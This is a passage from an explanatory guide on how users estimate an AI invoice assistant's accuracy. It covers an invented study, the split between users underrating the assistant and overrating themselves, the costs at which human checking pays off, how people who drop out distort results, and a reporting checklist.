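In the invented study, the three average estimates rise nearly in line with measured reliability, so their correlation is close to 1. The correlation across the 120 individual users is only about 0.3, because people who used the same version gave very different answers. The company can therefore use the group averages to rank its versions, but it can infer little from one user's estimate about which version that person had.

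It isn't always clear which kind of correlation a paper reports. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues report that perceived accuracy explained 65% of the variation in how often people followed the warning light. Their 30 participants gave 6,300 estimates, but the calculation used only about 100 data points, so each point must combine many answers. The relationship is probably much weaker for individual users. Steyvers and colleagues calculated discrimination for each participant but calibration error only for groups, because 40 questions per person gave too little data. Their calibration results therefore describe typical users and could hide large differences between people.

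### A utility judgement with the wrong sign

The company finds the 90% version too expensive to run and chooses a new one that is right 80% of the time. It recruits 50 more users, who process some invoices by hand and others with the assistant. They estimate the assistant's accuracy and their own accuracy without it.

| | Measured | Judged | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 80% | 68% | −12 |
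| User alone | 65% | 75% | +10 |
| Assistant's advantage | +15 | −7 | −22 |

The assistant is 15 points more accurate than its users, but they think it is 7 points less accurate than they are. They underestimate the assistant by 12 points and overestimate themselves by 10, which together account for the 22-point gap.

Correcting either mistake alone would reverse the judgement. If users knew the assistant's true accuracy but still overrated themselves, they would rate it 5 points above themselves (80 − 75). If they knew their own true accuracy but still underrated the assistant, the gap would be 3 points (68 − 65). The company can therefore start with whichever mistake is easier to show them. It should also calculate the difference for each user, because an average of −7 could include many people who already rate the assistant above themselves.

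People can get the comparison wrong in the other direction. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants inspected roads for potholes with a drone. When the weather worsened, those who received no prompts to reconsider kept relying on the automatic inspection, although it was now less reliable than their own. This finding comes from their behaviour, so it doesn't show whether they overrated the drone, underrated themselves or wanted to save effort.

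A study needs to measure users' own accuracy rather than rely on a general threshold. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that automation below about 70% to 75% reliability may leave people worse off than no automation. In the invented study, users are right 65% of the time on their own, so an assistant that was right 70% of the time would still be more accurate than they are.

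### When supervision pays for itself

The company also finds that accuracy rises from 80% to 88% when users check the assistant's decisions. Checking costs $2 per invoice in staff time, so checking 100 invoices costs $200 and prevents 8 errors. This saves money only if an error costs more than $25.

Lonkar gives the general rule. Checking has the lower expected cost when

accuracy without checking < 1 − error rate after checking − (cost of checking ÷ cost of an error)

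With the figures above, 0.80 must be less than 1 − 0.12 − (2 ÷ cost of an error), which again gives a break-even cost of $25 per error. That figure is only as certain as the gain from checking. If the gain could plausibly be from 3 to 13 points, the break-even cost could be from $67 down to $15.

Lijo's break-even correction time follows the same logic. In one experiment that Lijo analyses, consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who had the model and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes on average and were right 60.0% of the time. Those without the model took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Using AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but produced 24.5 extra wrong answers per hundred, so it was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

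A formula from Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, helps explain where the 88% comes from. They assume that a worker who detects an error redoes the task by hand, and that checking never spoils a right answer. Supervised accuracy is then

assistant's accuracy + (assistant's error rate × share of errors detected × user's accuracy alone)

Here, users would have to detect about 62% of errors, since 0.80 + (0.20 × 0.62 × 0.65) is about 0.88. They would redo about 12 of every 100 invoices, and the $2 has to cover this work as well as the checking. If a later version were right 90% of the time and users still detected 62% of its errors, checking would prevent only about 4 errors per 100 invoices. The break-even cost would double to about $50, so the company should repeat the calculation for each version.

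### Setting the preference beside the calculation

Of the 50 users, 36 (72%) say they want to approve every payment. This share can't be compared directly with the break-even cost of $25 per error, but the users' accuracy estimates help connect the two. Users think the assistant gets 32 of every 100 invoices wrong, but it gets 20 wrong. Checking prevents 8 of those 20 errors, or 40%. If users expect checking to prevent 40% of the 32 errors they imagine, or about 13, supervision seems worthwhile to them once an error costs about $16.

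If an error costs between $16 and $25, users may want supervision only because they underestimate the assistant, and seeing its record could change their minds. Above $25, supervision is worth the expense. Below $16, it isn't worth the expense even by users' own estimates, so those who want it probably have another reason, such as being responsible for mistakes.

A user's willingness to let the assistant work alone may also depend on who bears the loss when it is wrong. Huang and colleagues model workers who put in the effort of checking while their employer bears much of the loss from errors. Such workers may sensibly check less than their employer would like.

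A single average cost can also lead to the wrong design. Suppose that in every 100 invoices, an error costs $200 on the 10 large ones and $10 on the other 90. If the assistant and the people checking it do equally well on both kinds, the results per 100 invoices are as follows.

| Invoices checked | Cost of checking | Losses prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $200 | $232 | $32 |
| Large only | $20 | $160 | $140 |
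| Small only | $180 | $72 | −$108 |

Checking only the large invoices is better than checking everything, which is better than checking nothing. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves more generally that when people can review only a limited number of cases, they should review those with the largest expected saving. That saving depends on both the chance of an error and its cost, so a small invoice might also be worth checking if the assistant's confidence in it is very low.

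The company should therefore require approval for large invoices and let the assistant handle the small ones. It should show users both accuracy figures and then ask for their preference again. If most still want to approve small payments, it should ask why before overruling them. Users who fear blame for the assistant's errors may need a clear rule about who is responsible. Such a rule would cost less than $180 per hundred invoices.

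### People missing from the data

These figures come only from people who finished the study. Suppose 50 people had started with the 75% version and 10 had quit after a run of errors. The 40 who stayed gave an average estimate of 66%. If the other 10 would have said 40%, the average for everyone would have been about 61%. The company can't know what they would have said, but it can recalculate the result with low and high guesses to see whether the conclusion still holds. Estimates collected after each block help because they show what people thought before they quit.

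People who refuse to work without AI may be the ones it helps most, as METR found with software developers, and leaving them out would then make the measured benefit too small. In the invented study, the 65% for manual work would be too high if the weakest invoice checkers had skipped that part. Researchers should keep the manual part short, pay properly for it and record who declines it.

### Patterns, causes and checks

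The same average error can have several causes, and some patterns in users' answers are easy to misread. For example, users who report less confidence in AI answers to harder problems may seem to have good judgement but still be far too optimistic. Participants in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) showed this pattern. On one hard problem, their reported confidence in the answers was 93.8%, while actual accuracy was 47.8%.

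The kind of error also affects ratings. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked people to rate an AI that looked for people in images. Average ratings were 95 when it missed nobody, 66 when its misses were plausible and 54 when they were implausible.

People's behaviour can reveal knowledge that doesn't show up in their ratings. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, how much people depended on the aid changed with its reliability, but their trust ratings did not. Different questions can also produce almost the same answer. Ventura and colleagues found correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 between ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, all given on 0-to-100 sliders for the same case. This may be the halo effect described earlier.

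| Pattern | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates are too low by about the same amount for every version | Cautious answers, or extra weight on errors | Ask a random half of users for the number of errors instead |
| Underestimation grows as the system improves | Misjudged cases, estimates pulled towards the middle, or a ceiling effect | Have users mark each output, and add a much weaker version |
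| Estimates are far too high | Users can't see the errors | Reveal the outcomes to a random half before asking |
| Signed error is near zero but absolute error is large | Users are guessing, or two groups disagree | Plot every answer, and count those with no basis for an estimate |
| Equally accurate systems get different estimates | One makes stranger or more obvious errors | Have outsiders rate the errors without knowing which system made them |
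| Ratings stay flat while behaviour changes | The rating scale is too coarse or too general | Ask how many outputs were correct |
| Trust and accuracy ratings are almost identical | Users are reporting a general impression | Ask for a count first, and put trust on a separate page |
| Users prefer the less accurate way of working | They misjudge the system or themselves, or value something else | Split the utility gap, then ask for reasons |
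| Users want supervision that costs more than it saves | They expect too many errors, fear rare losses or feel responsible | Ask what they would choose if the system made no mistakes |
| Estimates rise from block to block | Users are learning, or dissatisfied users are leaving | Repeat the analysis with only those who finished |

### Reporting checklist

Several of these items come from Lijo's checklist for studies of time saved and from Lonkar's recommendations on human review. A report on users' estimates and preferences should include:

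1. The exact wording of every question, when users answered it, and what they had heard about the system beforehand.
2. How many cases each user saw, how often the system was right on them, and which outcomes the user could learn.
3. For each version, the number of users, measured reliability, average estimate, signed error and absolute error.
4. The sensitivity of estimates, with the reliability of each version tested.
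5. Intervals for the main results, and how the analysis dealt with repeated answers from the same people and related cases.
6. The share of users who gave the highest possible answer, exactly half, or no estimate.
7. Measured and estimated accuracy for the user alone, with the utility gap split into its two parts.
8. The full text of each way of working on offer, the share of users who chose it, and their reasons.
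9. The accuracy and cost of each way of working, and the error cost at which supervision starts to pay, with a plausible range.
10. How many of the system's errors the people checking it accepted, how many right answers they changed, and how long they took.
11. How many people left, refused a condition or were excluded, at what point and with which version.
12. Which analyses the researchers planned before they saw the data.
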